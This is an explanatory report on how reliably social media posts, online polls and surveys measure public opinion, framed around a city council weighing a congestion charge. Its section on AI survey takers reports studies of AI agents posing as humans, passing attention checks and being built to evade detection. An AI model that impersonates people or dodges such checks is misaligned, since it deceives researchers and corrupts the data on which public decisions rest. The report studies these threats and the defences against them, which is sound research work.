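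### Polls that users run on X

Any X user can post a poll, and other users vote by clicking an option. These polls avoid labelling error because voters choose their own answers, so no model has to guess them. They still have error from who takes part and from fake votes.

*Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (Scarano, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,753 Twitter polls from the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, with just over a million votes in total. In the median 2020 poll, Trump had 60%, compared with 43% in conventional polls and about 47% in the election. The gap was larger in polls with more votes. Among the 15% of polls with the most votes, Trump's median was 69% in 2016 and 86% in 2020.

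In a companion study, *Election Polls on Social Media* (2024), the same team estimated that users posted about 130,000 polls on the 2020 candidates, which drew more than 20 million votes. The results had a standard deviation of about 27 points, compared with about 3 for conventional polls, so a single poll of this kind gives an analyst almost no information.

#### Bought votes

The team also tested how easy the polls are to rig. They posted polls, cast one real vote in each and bought 100 fake votes from each of several online shops. The shops delivered between 120 and 138. X's public count included the fake votes, but the private count that only the poll's author can see showed the one real vote.

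The gap between public and private vote counts offered a way to look for fake votes in real polls. The researchers asked 984 people who had posted 2020 election polls for their private counts, and 22 replied. Their polls had 3,605 public votes and 1,555 private ones, so 57% of the public votes were questionable. But a poll the researchers ran among colleagues, with no fake votes, also had a 40% gap (33 of 82 votes).

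Those figures allow a rough estimate of contamination. If X's private count normally leaves out 40% of genuine votes, 1,555 private votes correspond to about 2,590 genuine ones. The remaining 1,010 or so, 28% of the total, would be fake. In polls showing Trump at 60%, the Horowitz and Manski bounds then put his share of genuine votes between 44% and 83%. Fake votes could therefore explain anywhere from none to all of the gap between his support in these polls and in conventional ones.

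Other evidence points mostly to who took part. The people who shared or liked the polls leaned Republican, and polls with more Republicans among them gave Trump more votes. The share of likely bots among them had no statistically significant effect on the result. However, all the polls posted before election day had more questionable votes than the experiment with colleagues would predict. Bots were also more common among the accounts sharing and liking election polls in the two weeks before the vote than in the two weeks after. With only 22 replies, the researchers could not say how much this mattered.

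#### Correcting the lean

Scarano and colleagues then tried to remove the bias. X doesn't show who voted in a poll, so they used the people who shared or liked each poll as stand-ins. They used software to estimate these people's age, gender, location and politics, and measured how Trump's share changed with the makeup of this group. They then calculated what the polls would have shown if the participants had matched the electorate.

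The corrected estimates were 0.9 points from the result in 2016 and 1.9 points from it in 2020. Errors rose sharply when the method used fewer than about a hundred polls. The estimates were also much less accurate for particular groups, differing from exit polls by 8 to 10 points on average.

The correction relied on information that isn't available before an election. The researchers took the make-up of the electorate, including its political leanings, from exit polls of the same election, which news organisations adjust to match the official result. Knowing how many Republicans, Democrats and moderates voted largely reveals who won. The study therefore shows that who takes part in these polls can account for nearly all of their lean, but not that anyone could have used the polls to predict the result.

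### Earlier claims about Twitter and elections

Researchers have been trying to predict elections from Twitter since about 2010. An early study of Germany's 2009 election found that each party's share of tweets was close to its share of the vote, but critics showed that the same method would have predicted a win for the small Pirate Party if the study had included it. In a review of this research, *No, You Cannot Predict Elections with Twitter* (2012), Daniel Gayo-Avello objected that most of the predictions were made after the results were known, that researchers each counted votes in their own way and ignored who was tweeting, and that they compared their accuracy with chance instead of with simple rules such as expecting the incumbent to win. Cerina's work meets several of these objections because he published before the vote and weighted his sample, but the objection about simple rules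 still applies.

Researchers' choices can also determine whether a method looks good. *Measuring relative opinion from location-based social media* estimated state results in 2016 from tweets and compared them with a large national survey, which had the wrong winner in seven states. The Twitter method did worse than the survey when it started with four labels and better when it started with eight or more.

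### Why elections are the easiest test

Past votes make elections unusually easy to estimate, because most people vote for the same party again. Suppose half of a city's adults voted for a candidate last time, and 95% of them and 5% of everyone else support the candidate now, so true support is 50%. If supporters are twice as likely to post as opponents, 66.7% of posters will be supporters, an error of nearly 17 points.

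Weighting by past vote removes most of this error. Among the candidate's former voters, the share in favour rises only from 95% to 97.4%, because hardly anyone in that group is against. Among everyone else, it rises from 5% to 9.5%. Weighting each half correctly gives an estimate of 53.5%.

Now suppose that half the city voted for the mayor who is proposing the congestion charge. If 60% of the mayor's voters and 20% of everyone else support the charge, true support is 40%. Supporters are again twice as likely to post.

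| | Candidate | Congestion charge |
|---|---|---|
| True support | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Share of posters in favour | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| Estimate after weighting by past vote | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Remaining error | 3.5 points | 14.2 points |

The method, platform and difference in posting rates are the same in both columns. The estimate for the charge is much worse because past votes are a poor predictor of what people think of it. Cerina's accuracy in 2024 therefore can't be assumed for a question like this one. An analyst could improve the estimate by using results from an earlier vote on a similar charge, but most policy questions have never been on a ballot.

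Candidates also get far more attention from pollsters. The survey company Verasight, which has a commercial interest in the result, compared the strongest simulated polls it could build with its own survey data. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the simulations reproduced overall opinion on a narrow set of prominent partisan questions but failed on almost everything else. One reason it gives for the difference is that language models may have learned a lot from the thousands of published polls about Trump.

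Elections also let pollsters correct their methods. Cerina could learn that PoSSUM had missed the shift among Hispanic voters because Nevada and Arizona published their results. If the council adopts the charge without a referendum, its analyst will have no vote count from which to learn that 54% should have been 40%.

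## Can opinion surveys be trusted as the check?

A survey is the only check on the analyst's figure unless the charge goes to a referendum. Online opt-in surveys are the quickest to buy, but they have the kind of selection bias that Bradley and colleagues measured in the vaccine surveys, and they contain false answers.

A retired bus driver who joins a survey panel and opposes the charge gives a true answer. If the panel has too many people like him, weighting may help. But if someone abroad claims to be a 24-year-old resident and ticks the first box, the council learns nothing about the city from that answer. Weighting can make this worse, because a panel with too few young people will give the answer extra weight. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) uses the term "bogus respondents" for survey takers who make no effort to answer truthfully and just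 want to finish quickly and collect the reward.

### The Holocaust poll

In December 2023, an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The result made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). Pew doubted it and put the same question to 5,140 members of its own randomly recruited panel. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 3% of under-30s in the panel agreed, the same share as in every other age group. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of under-30s opposed legal abortion in all or most circumstances, compared with 23% in Pew's panel.

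Pew would not have chosen that wording. People with no opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they see, and "is a myth" is ambiguous. But both surveys used the same words, so the wording alone can't explain the 17-point gap between them.

Pew had already found people giving answers that were almost certainly false. In a February 2022 experiment, it asked opt-in respondents whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, which almost no American does. Among those who said they were under 30, 12% said yes. So did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic, compared with 2% of everyone else.

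### How 5% of answers can create a movement

In 2020 Pew found that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in surveys were bogus, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 50 bogus respondents, and half of them say yes to any question. If 1% of the public holds some extreme view, about 10 of the 950 genuine respondents will say yes, along with 25 bogus ones. The survey will then put support at 3.5%, more than three times the true figure, and about seven in ten of the yes answers will be bogus.

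The same 50 careless respondents hardly affect the estimate for a common view. If 40% of the public supports the congestion charge, 380 genuine respondents and 25 careless ones say yes, and the survey reports 40.5%. The mixture formula is the same one used for invented residents. Careless answers pull every figure towards the percentage of careless people who say yes, so a figure near zero changes the most.

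Careless respondents do not always split evenly between answers. Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, found that such respondents could move approval ratings by several percentage points. For example, if 6% of respondents approve of everything and true approval is 40%, a survey will report 43.6%.

Young people are a special case because so many bogus respondents claim to be young. Suppose 190 of the 950 genuine respondents are under 30, and 25 of the 50 careless ones say they are. Of the 215 respondents who report being under 30, 6.7% appear to hold the view that 1% of genuine respondents hold, against 2.6% of the rest. A newspaper could report that young people are more than twice as likely to hold it, although age makes no difference among genuine respondents.

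It isn't certain why bogus respondents claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center suggests that researchers want respondents from these groups, so claiming to belong to one helps a person qualify for more surveys. Questions about Hispanic ethnicity are also often yes-or-no, and bogus respondents tend to say yes. In a 2023 comparison, errors in opt-in surveys were nearly twice as large on average for these two groups as for the whole population.

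This complicates one of the tests of PoSSUM. Cerina judged its figures for Hispanic and young voters against an average of other polls. That average may include opt-in surveys, which measure these groups least accurately. The Nevada result supports his finding for Hispanic voters, but no vote count can confirm his finding for young voters.

By the mixture formula, bogus respondents would have made up about 18% of the under-30s in the Holocaust poll if all of them agreed with the statement, and 36% if half did. To produce the abortion gap, about a third of the under-30s would have to be bogus, even if all of those respondents took the anti-abortion side. Pew treats both gaps as what many bogus respondents would produce. Bogus respondents probably explain most of the difference, but some of the abortion gap may come from who joined the opt-in sample.

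### Screening them out

Survey companies try to remove these people. Mercer tested three ways of doing so on an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans in the two weeks after the 2024 election.

Trap questions ask about things that nobody could truthfully claim. Of these respondents, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew made up. In all, 18% fell for at least one of four traps, so even the best single trap caught little more than half of them. The second method was a commercial system that screens people with a few short questions before the survey. The third kept only people who gave a name and address that matched a record in a national voter file.

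| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions | Gave a problematic written answer | Harris's lead in reported votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 12% | 0 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 7% | 3 points |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 5% | 6 points |
| Matching to the voter file | 64% | 12% | About 12% | 7 points |

Matching respondents to official records made the sample worse, because the half who declined to give their details had answered more carefully. Only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, perhaps someone else's. As in the net neutrality docket, a real name and address did not show that the answer came from that person.

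Trap questions and prescreening improved the answers. Before screening, 43% of respondents chose to deny undocumented immigrants a legal way to stay when that option came first, and 34% when it came second. Attentive people would give nearly the same answer either way. Removing respondents who failed a trap question cut the gap from 9 points to 4.

In the last column of the table, every method of cleaning the data moved the result further from the truth. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so the unscreened tie was the closest of the four results. Pew Research Center attributes this to two errors that had been cancelling out. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and bogus ones mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. Those who said yes to ten or more questions favoured him by 30 points. In an earlier study about the 2020 election, the same kind of respondents favoured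 Biden by 34 to 51 points, so they are probably just naming the winner. Nobody can do that before the vote, so this finding doesn't show which way bogus respondents would push a pre-election poll.

For the council, this means that a survey and a social media estimate can agree by accident, and that a survey company can improve its data yet get a worse headline figure.

### An AI that answers surveys

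Traps and attention checks are designed to catch false respondents who are lazy. In November 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College published a study in the journal PNAS of an AI system that took surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of attention checks across 6,000 trials, according to The Quantum Record's *Fraudulent Data Influencing Decision-Making*. In the study, Westwood also calculated for seven national polls that 10 to 52 added responses could have changed the leader.

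Those numbers are small because the polls were close, and as many responses from careless or hired humans would have had the same effect. Westwood showed that software could supply such responses without being caught by the usual checks. In Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) he concludes, "We can no longer trust that survey responses are coming from real people." This goes further than the experiment, which tested whether an AI could answer a survey but didn't measure how many were doing so.

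Rothschild and colleagues reply that Westwood treats three different things as one: people who use a chatbot to help with an answer, an agent that completes a survey after someone gives it the link, and an agent that operates in a survey company's panel without human help. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because the large panels keep a history for each member, check devices and look for unusual patterns across surveys. An agent would have to build up a believable record over time as well as answer a single survey well. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody else can check the central result.

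Westwood and a colleague, Samuel Frederick, had meanwhile checked real data from one survey platform for AI use, looking at typing speed and signs of pasted text, and reported that contamination was "real and substantial". Rothschild and colleagues reply that the audit has no published questionnaire or sampling plan. They also argue that the contamination rate it reported is probably too high, because the pair seem not to have used the established ways of discouraging chatbot use. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they posted it themselves. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey takers, and Rothschild used to advise it.

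### Counting the agents

Two larger studies in 2026 tried to measure how many AI agents were taking surveys.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports on a survey of 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from 10 platforms. In 12 of the groups, under 1% of responses were probably not human. The share was about 16% in the thirteenth group, which came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Cerina and Duch had also hired their human raters. Those responses were inconsistent and showed poor understanding, so they looked more like scripted bots than modern AI. When the researchers ran AI agents through the survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure of quality. The researchers conclude that careless humans are a much bigger problem than agents.

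Prolific paid for this study and built the detection tool it used. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors are Prolific employees, including the lead author, Andrew Gordon, who also signed the reply to Westwood, and that a third is a past adviser to the firm. Westwood declined an invitation to join the study, and he points out that Prolific has a financial stake and that outsiders can't test the tool. Prolific says the tool correctly identified all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and all 124 completed by humans. That is good evidence about the five kinds of agent in the trial, one of which Prolific had made, but weaker evidence about an agent designed to avoid detection. The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, so a researcher who skips that filter may get worse data. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief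 executive, cites the results as grounds for calling the threat "more hypothetical than empirical".

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tested their checks for AI agents on 211 volunteers who took the survey in person. They dropped any check that many humans failed or that AI agents usually passed, which left five of the 12. Only 2.4% of the volunteers failed any of the five, while every off-the-shelf AI agent with ordinary instructions failed at least one.

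| Where respondents came from | Respondents | Failed at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

If the checks catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of human respondents online, as they did with the in-person volunteers, the formula for correcting a detector's count gives about 4% agents on Prolific, 18% on Qualtrics and 40% on Mechanical Turk. These estimates are rough because the samples were small, and Prolific's rate was not significantly different from that of the in-person volunteers.

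The two studies agree that Mechanical Turk is the worst source and that Prolific is among the better ones, but they disagree on the platforms in between. Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what their checks detect. Prolific's tool checks for software operating the survey, whereas Zhang and colleagues also flag unusual typing and pasting. They acknowledge that a real person will trigger these flags by copying an answer from a chatbot. If this explanation is right, fully automated respondents are rare on most platforms, and people who let a chatbot write their answers are more common.

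Either kind can change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, and their Mechanical Turk sample rated it far more acceptable than in-person volunteers did (2.33 against 0.86). After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the rating fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the volunteers' rating. False respondents are likely to differ from genuine ones more on this question than on almost any other, so the effect on most topics is probably smaller.

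Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could get through undetected. The six who didn't know the checks failed completely. The one who knew all the checks succeeded, but that agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 reward. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to think that undetected agents are rare. It is a good reason when people take surveys for money, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to change the result. In the earlier example of a 48–52 split, a lobby group needed 40 invented supporters to produce a tie, and 40 responses at that price would cost about $250. The group would still have to get 40 believable members into a panel and have the company invite them, which is the obstacle Rothschild and colleagues describe.

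### People paid to pretend

People as well as bots submit fraudulent survey responses. Leib Litman, a researcher at CloudResearch, traced many apparent bots to people abroad who fill in surveys for a living, some of whom buy and sell other people's accounts, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. US prosecutors have charged eight people with conspiring to bill $10 million for fraudulent market survey data (Langer Research, 2026). *Data Quality in Online Crowdsourced Surveys* describes schemes in which organisers paid people to impersonate genuine survey takers and hid their locations.

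A survey with an open link is the easiest target for fake responses. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire that Australian foot-care researchers shared through social media and professional groups in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334 responses, most of which the researchers suspected were generated by AI. The council would run the same risk if it posted its own questionnaire about the charge on its Facebook page.

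### Polls with no respondents at all

Some published polls are made up without surveying anyone. In August 2026 a firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had invented its results, calling them a "short-term social experiment". Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that one of its polls put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. Another had Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, almost 12 points ahead, and she cited it as a sign of momentum before deleting the post. The motive of the man behind the firm, a 21-year-old recent graduate, is unclear. PBS News' *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* reports a burst of trading on prediction markets soon after one fake poll came out, though prices moved little.

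The Wisconsin poll matched most observers' view that Hong was the favourite. An invented poll that copies the consensus is hard to spot until the votes are counted, and if the issue never reaches a ballot, nobody may ever spot it.

AAPOR (2026) responded by advising journalists to question pollsters about their methods, especially when a result is surprising. Two months later, a second fake firm, Wedgewood Polls, was found to have passed that kind of questioning. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) explains that the *New York Times* had cited about 15 of its polls since June after asking who ran it, how it drew its samples and who paid. FiftyPlusOne, the polling average that refuses simulated respondents, had also confirmed that one of the firm's two named pollsters had worked in the industry and reviewed its methods statement in detail, according to *FiftyPlusOne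 just caught a pollster faking data* (Radcliffe, Morris and Burton, 2026). Wedgewood even sent raw data, which it had also invented. Five days later, FiftyPlusOne told the firm its suspicions, and Wedgewood confessed publicly the same day.

A published method is only a minimum requirement, because anyone can write a plausible one. It is better evidence that a survey can be trusted when outsiders can compare it with a record, such as years of past surveys, response rates and data files that other researchers have used.

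### Which surveys can still serve

The safest check is a probability-based panel like Pew's. Nobody can volunteer for one, so a fraudster can't sign up repeatedly. Mercer considers these panels generally immune to bogus respondents, and in Pew's 2023 comparison only 1% to 2% of their members said yes to ten or more of 16 unrelated questions, against 8% in opt-in samples. A 2026 study by Pape and Price, quoted by Langer Research, also found disengaged answers to be far rarer in probability panels. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, rates the risk from AI as lower in settings that vet people's identity, and cautions that nobody has independently tested the online platforms' own defences against determined attackers.

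An opt-in survey can still be useful for measuring a common view across the whole population, if the company screens its respondents. It is a poor check on anything rare, or on what young or Hispanic people think.

Random recruitment has limits too. It doesn't eliminate careless answers, and if 2% of a panel's members answer carelessly, half of them with a yes, the panel can't reliably distinguish a view held by 1% of people from one held by nobody. Panel members can also ask a chatbot for answers. Response rates are low, with Pew's cumulative rate at 3%. That does no harm if people who respond have similar views to those who don't, but pollsters usually can't verify this. Even the Axios–Ipsos poll, the most accurate of the three main vaccine surveys, overestimated vaccination by about four percentage points.

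National panels are also too small for local questions. Of the 9,750 members who answered Pew's survey in late May, about 40 would live in an American city of one million adults. The council would have to draw its own sample of addresses. At the 30% response rate of Pew's reference survey, getting 1,000 answers would require about 3,300 invitations and probably take some weeks. The margin of sampling error would be 3 points either way. If supporters of the charge were 1.1 times as likely to reply as opponents, the survey would show 42.3% instead of the true 40%. That is accurate enough to show that the analyst's 54% is badly wrong, but if the city were split 49–51, the survey couldn't show which side was ahead.

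## How wrong are politicians about what voters think?

Before seeing any survey, some councillors are sure that residents hate the congestion charge and others that the city is ready for it. They will rely on these impressions when they vote if they have no better figure. The analyst's estimate should therefore be compared with the councillors' guesses as well as with the truth. An estimate that is 14 points wrong is poor, but it would still be an improvement if the guesses were 20 points wrong.

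### Nine issues in American districts

For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2017) collected 3,765 completed questionnaires from US state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked what percentage of people in the politician's district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." They then compared these guesses with public opinion in the same districts, measured mainly by the survey that Cerina used to build his population table, then called the Cooperative Congressional Election Study.

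| Proposal | Support in the average district | Politicians' average guess | Error in the conservative direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | 36 points |
| Abolish all federal welfare programmes | 9% | 32% | 22 points |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% | 18 points |
| Universal healthcare | 57% | 43% | 13 points |
| Let police question anyone they suspect is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
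| Always allow abortion | 55% | 46% | 9 points |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants with jobs | 46% | 37% | 9 points |
| Same-sex marriage (2014) | 57% | 50% | 7 points |
| Let employers refuse to cover birth control | 44% | 47% | 4 points |

In all nine errors, politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than the survey showed. Both parties made this mistake on almost every issue, but Republicans' errors were much larger. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician believed that people opposed it by nearly three to one.

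Averages like these understate how wrong individual politicians are, because high guesses cancel out low ones. On same-sex marriage, the average guess was 7 points too low, but the typical politician was off by about 16 points. Across all the issues in 2014, the typical error ranged from 16 points for politicians who called themselves liberal to 28 for those who called themselves extremely conservative. A councillor's private guess is an individual one, so the typical individual error is the fairer baseline for the analyst, whose estimate of 54% for the congestion charge was 14 points off.

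Politicians' impressions are also a low bar for a social media estimate to beat. A politician who had answered "50%" to all seven questions in the 2014 survey would have been about 11 points from opinion in the average district, and somewhat further out in unusual ones. The real politicians' typical error was about 21 points. Copying the national polls would have been more accurate still, because national support was within four points of the average district's on all seven questions. In the city, a councillor who wrote down 50% would have been 10 points out, which is closer than the analyst. So a social media estimate can beat politicians' impressions and still be no better than a flat guess of 50%. On a national issue, the analyst should also compare the estimate with published polls. No such polls exist for a local charge, so the only comparisons available are politicians' guesses and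 the flat 50%.

The politicians guessed higher support for a policy in districts where support was higher, and the relationship was strong. They could tell a liberal district from a conservative one, but they overestimated how conservative districts were across the whole range.

The surveys were conducted during Barack Obama's presidency, when conservative groups were unusually active. Broockman and Skovron did not expect the conservative lean in politicians' estimates to be permanent and thought it might shrink or reverse under a Republican president.

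### Four other countries, and several explanations

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, interviewed 866 elected representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Like American politicians, most of them judged the public to be more conservative than it was. These countries have very different electoral systems, so American primaries or talk radio can't be the whole explanation.

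#### Politicians assume that people agree with them

Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Projection in Politicians’ Perceptions of Public Opinion*, also surveyed 866 politicians in those four countries. Each politician read eight or nine policy proposals, rated their own agreement on a five-step scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree", and guessed what share of the public was in favour. Each step towards agreement raised the guess by about 3 percentage points, whatever the public thought, and raised guesses about their own party's voters by about 6 points. Two politicians of the same party at opposite ends of the scale would therefore differ by about 24 points in their guesses about the same voters.

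Psychologists use the term "projection" for the tendency to assume that others share your views. It led politicians to make mistakes when they disagreed with the public. They were wrong about which side the majority was on 39% of the time, compared with 19% for politicians who agreed with the majority. Holding office didn't seem to help much, since ordinary citizens made this mistake no more often than politicians did, except in Germany.

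But projection is often a good guess, because politicians agree with the public more often than not. Politicians were wrong about which side had the majority 24% of the time when their estimate of general opinion matched their own view, and 49% of the time when it went against their view. Warning politicians about projection may therefore achieve little. Sevenans and colleagues cite an experiment by Miguel Pereira in which such a warning reduced projection without making the guesses more accurate.

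Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The people think what I think*, found the same pattern among unelected American elites, including lobbyists, civil servants and political journalists. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that these elites overestimated public support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 points and underestimated support for those they strongly opposed by the same amount. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, give the paper's figure as about 10 points. The error varied little by party or profession.

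Projection alone can't produce the conservative lean, though. It would make left-wing politicians overestimate how left-wing the public is, and the Democrats in Broockman and Skovron's study mostly erred the other way. Furnas and LaPira found no overall lean among unelected elites, which is what we would expect from projection alone. But about eight of their ten proposals were associated with the Democratic Party, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

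#### Some constituents call more often

Furnas suggested in the same interview that elected politicians differ because they hear directly from the public, and that the people who call offices and attend meetings tend to be older, whiter and better off. He had not tested this. Broockman and Skovron had some evidence for a similar explanation based on party. In a 2008 survey, 36% of Republicans and 26% of Democrats said they had contacted their member of the House of Representatives. In districts with a Republican member, Republicans made up 50% of the people but 62% of those who made contact.

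That is the same selection problem as with posts. If 80% of Republicans and 20% of everyone else hold some conservative view, then 50% of people in a half-Republican district hold it, but 57% of those who contact the office do. A member who treated the calls as a poll would overestimate support by 7 points, which is as large as the error on same-sex marriage but much smaller than the error on background checks. Guns may be a special case, since 46% of gun owners in the National Rifle Association say they have contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 12% of people who don't own guns.

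The timing also fits the contact explanation. Between 1980 and 1992 the two parties' supporters contacted Congress at similar rates, and the older surveys of politicians that Broockman and Skovron could find don't show the same lean, although those surveys have serious limitations. But the contact data cover Congress and the data on guesses cover state politicians, so nobody has checked whether the individuals who hear from the most conservatives make the largest errors. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) report in *Beyond the mean* that Pilet and colleagues found no support for this explanation when they looked outside the United States.

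#### Staff listen to organised groups

Politicians also learn about voters through their aides. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that the staff also misjudged constituents' opinions. Aides who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had a more skewed picture. This is a correlation, and conservative aides may both prefer such groups and project conservative views onto the district. Experiments by Furnas point to such a preference: staff were about 15 percentage points more likely to choose a hypothetical policy paper if it came from a source on their own side.

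Projection is the best supported of these explanations, and it accounts well for the differences between politicians. The lean they share is harder to explain. Skewed contact and interest groups could each produce it in the United States, but it also appears in Belgium and Switzerland, so either those countries have a similar skew or the lean has another cause.

### Drawing the public instead of guessing a number

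Part of the gap may come from researchers asking politicians for a single figure. Politicians tend to think of their constituents as groups, such as pensioners, shopkeepers and students, and may seldom need to sum them up in one number.

In early 2024, Dias and colleagues asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to estimate their constituents' ideology on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Each politician answered two questions in random order. In one, they placed their average constituent on the scale. In the other, they distributed 20 tokens, each representing 5% of residents, along the scale to show how the whole population was spread.

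The single answers put the average constituent 0.67 points too far to the right. The averages of the drawings were 0.19 points too far, so drawing removed about 70% of the error. For comparison, the gap between Canadian men and women on the same scale is about 0.5 points.

The random order helps to show why the drawings were better. Politicians who gave the single answer after drawing did much better than those who gave it first, and this carry-over accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Dias and colleagues conclude that drawing makes people think harder, and that the format itself accounts for the rest. Drawing may also help because spreading tokens widely over a scale puts the average near the middle, which is an improvement whenever the real average is near the middle.

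Politicians first placed tokens for people like themselves, then placed too many for conservatives. These errors roughly cancelled out for left-wing politicians but added up for right-wing ones. This explains why the conservative lean in the estimates is strongest among right-wing politicians, but not why politicians placed too many tokens for conservatives.

The experiment covered general ideology, and nobody has yet shown that drawing improves guesses about a particular policy. Still, it gives the analyst a reason to measure the councillors' impressions carefully before comparing them with an estimate. A hurried question in a corridor will make the councillors seem less accurate than they are. It would be fairer to ask each of them, in writing and before they see the estimate, how many residents out of 20 in each age group support the charge.

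### Is the yardstick right?

All these errors are gaps between a politician's guess and a survey result, and the survey may be wrong. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study draws on an online opt-in panel, the kind of sample whose weaknesses showed in the vaccine surveys. The average gaps in the table come from its raw weighted answers, while the errors of individual politicians also depend on MRP, which Broockman and Skovron used to estimate opinion in each district. In Europe and Canada, Sevenans and colleagues similarly used online quota samples, except in Switzerland, where they had a probability sample. If online panels lean liberal in most countries, politicians' guesses in most countries would appear too conservative.

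Broockman and Skovron checked their survey against national polls from the same period, most of which were telephone polls of randomly dialled numbers. On background checks, the polls found 85% or 86% support and the survey found 87%. On assault rifles, the polls found 57% and 59%, and the survey found 61%. On legal status for immigrants, the survey's 47% was at the conservative end of the polls' range, so using a different poll would usually have made the politicians' estimates look less accurate.

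The match was poorer on other questions. On birth control, the only comparable poll they list found 51%, while their survey found 43%, a difference twice as large as the politicians' error. They found no poll to compare with the question about police and immigrants. They also dropped an abortion question because the survey result was clearly wrong. It showed 50% in favour of allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, while another national study found 28%. More than a third of those who agreed had also said that abortion should always be legal, so these respondents had probably missed the word "only".

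The ratio of posting rates used earlier in the city gives a rough idea of how much selection could explain. Suppose the politicians were right about background checks and true support was 48.5%, and the survey showed 84.3% only because supporters were keener to answer. Dividing the odds in the survey by the odds in the population gives

(84.3 ÷ 15.7) ÷ (48.5 ÷ 51.5) = 5.7

Even after weighting, supporters would have to be 5.7 times as likely as opponents to take part, which isn't credible, particularly when telephone polls agree with the survey. The same calculation gives ratios of 4.5 for abolishing welfare, 2.1 for assault rifles, 1.7 for universal healthcare, and between 1.15 and 1.6 for the other five issues. Ratios near 1.15 are ordinary, and the parties differ in X use by about that much. Selection could therefore explain all of the gap on birth control and perhaps most of the gap on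 same-sex marriage, but only a small part of the largest gaps.

Another check, which doesn't depend on the survey being accurate, compares guesses in the small number of districts where both candidates replied. On same-sex marriage, the Democrats' guesses were about 3 points too liberal by the survey's figures, and the Republicans' were about 10 points too conservative. Both were describing the same people, so at least one side was wrong even if the survey was too. This supports the finding that the parties' guesses differ, but not the finding that both lean the same way.

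People's survey answers can also differ from how they vote. In November 2016 Maine rejected a ballot measure to extend background checks to private gun sales, with about 48% in favour, and Nevada passed a similar one with just over 50%. These are only two states, the measures had details that a survey question leaves out, and opponents campaigned hard. But the results were much closer to the politicians' average guess of 48% than to the survey's 84%. Broockman and Skovron asked how many people would agree with a statement, and the politicians' answers were badly wrong. But a politician asked about support may instead estimate how much would remain after a campaign. Councillors who expect a referendum on the congestion charge have good reason to think that way.

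### When the councillor and the analyst read the same posts

McGregor's two studies of the 2016 US election showed that politicians and journalists already use social media to judge public opinion, without an analyst's help. Campaign staff also used it to show reporters that their candidate had support. Pablo Barberá and colleagues compared the subjects that members of Congress and the public tweeted about in 2013 and 2014. Members of Congress were more likely to follow the public's choice of subject than to lead it, and they followed their own supporters more than the public at large. This is evidence about which subjects politicians notice, but it doesn't show whether social media makes their guesses about public opinion better or worse.

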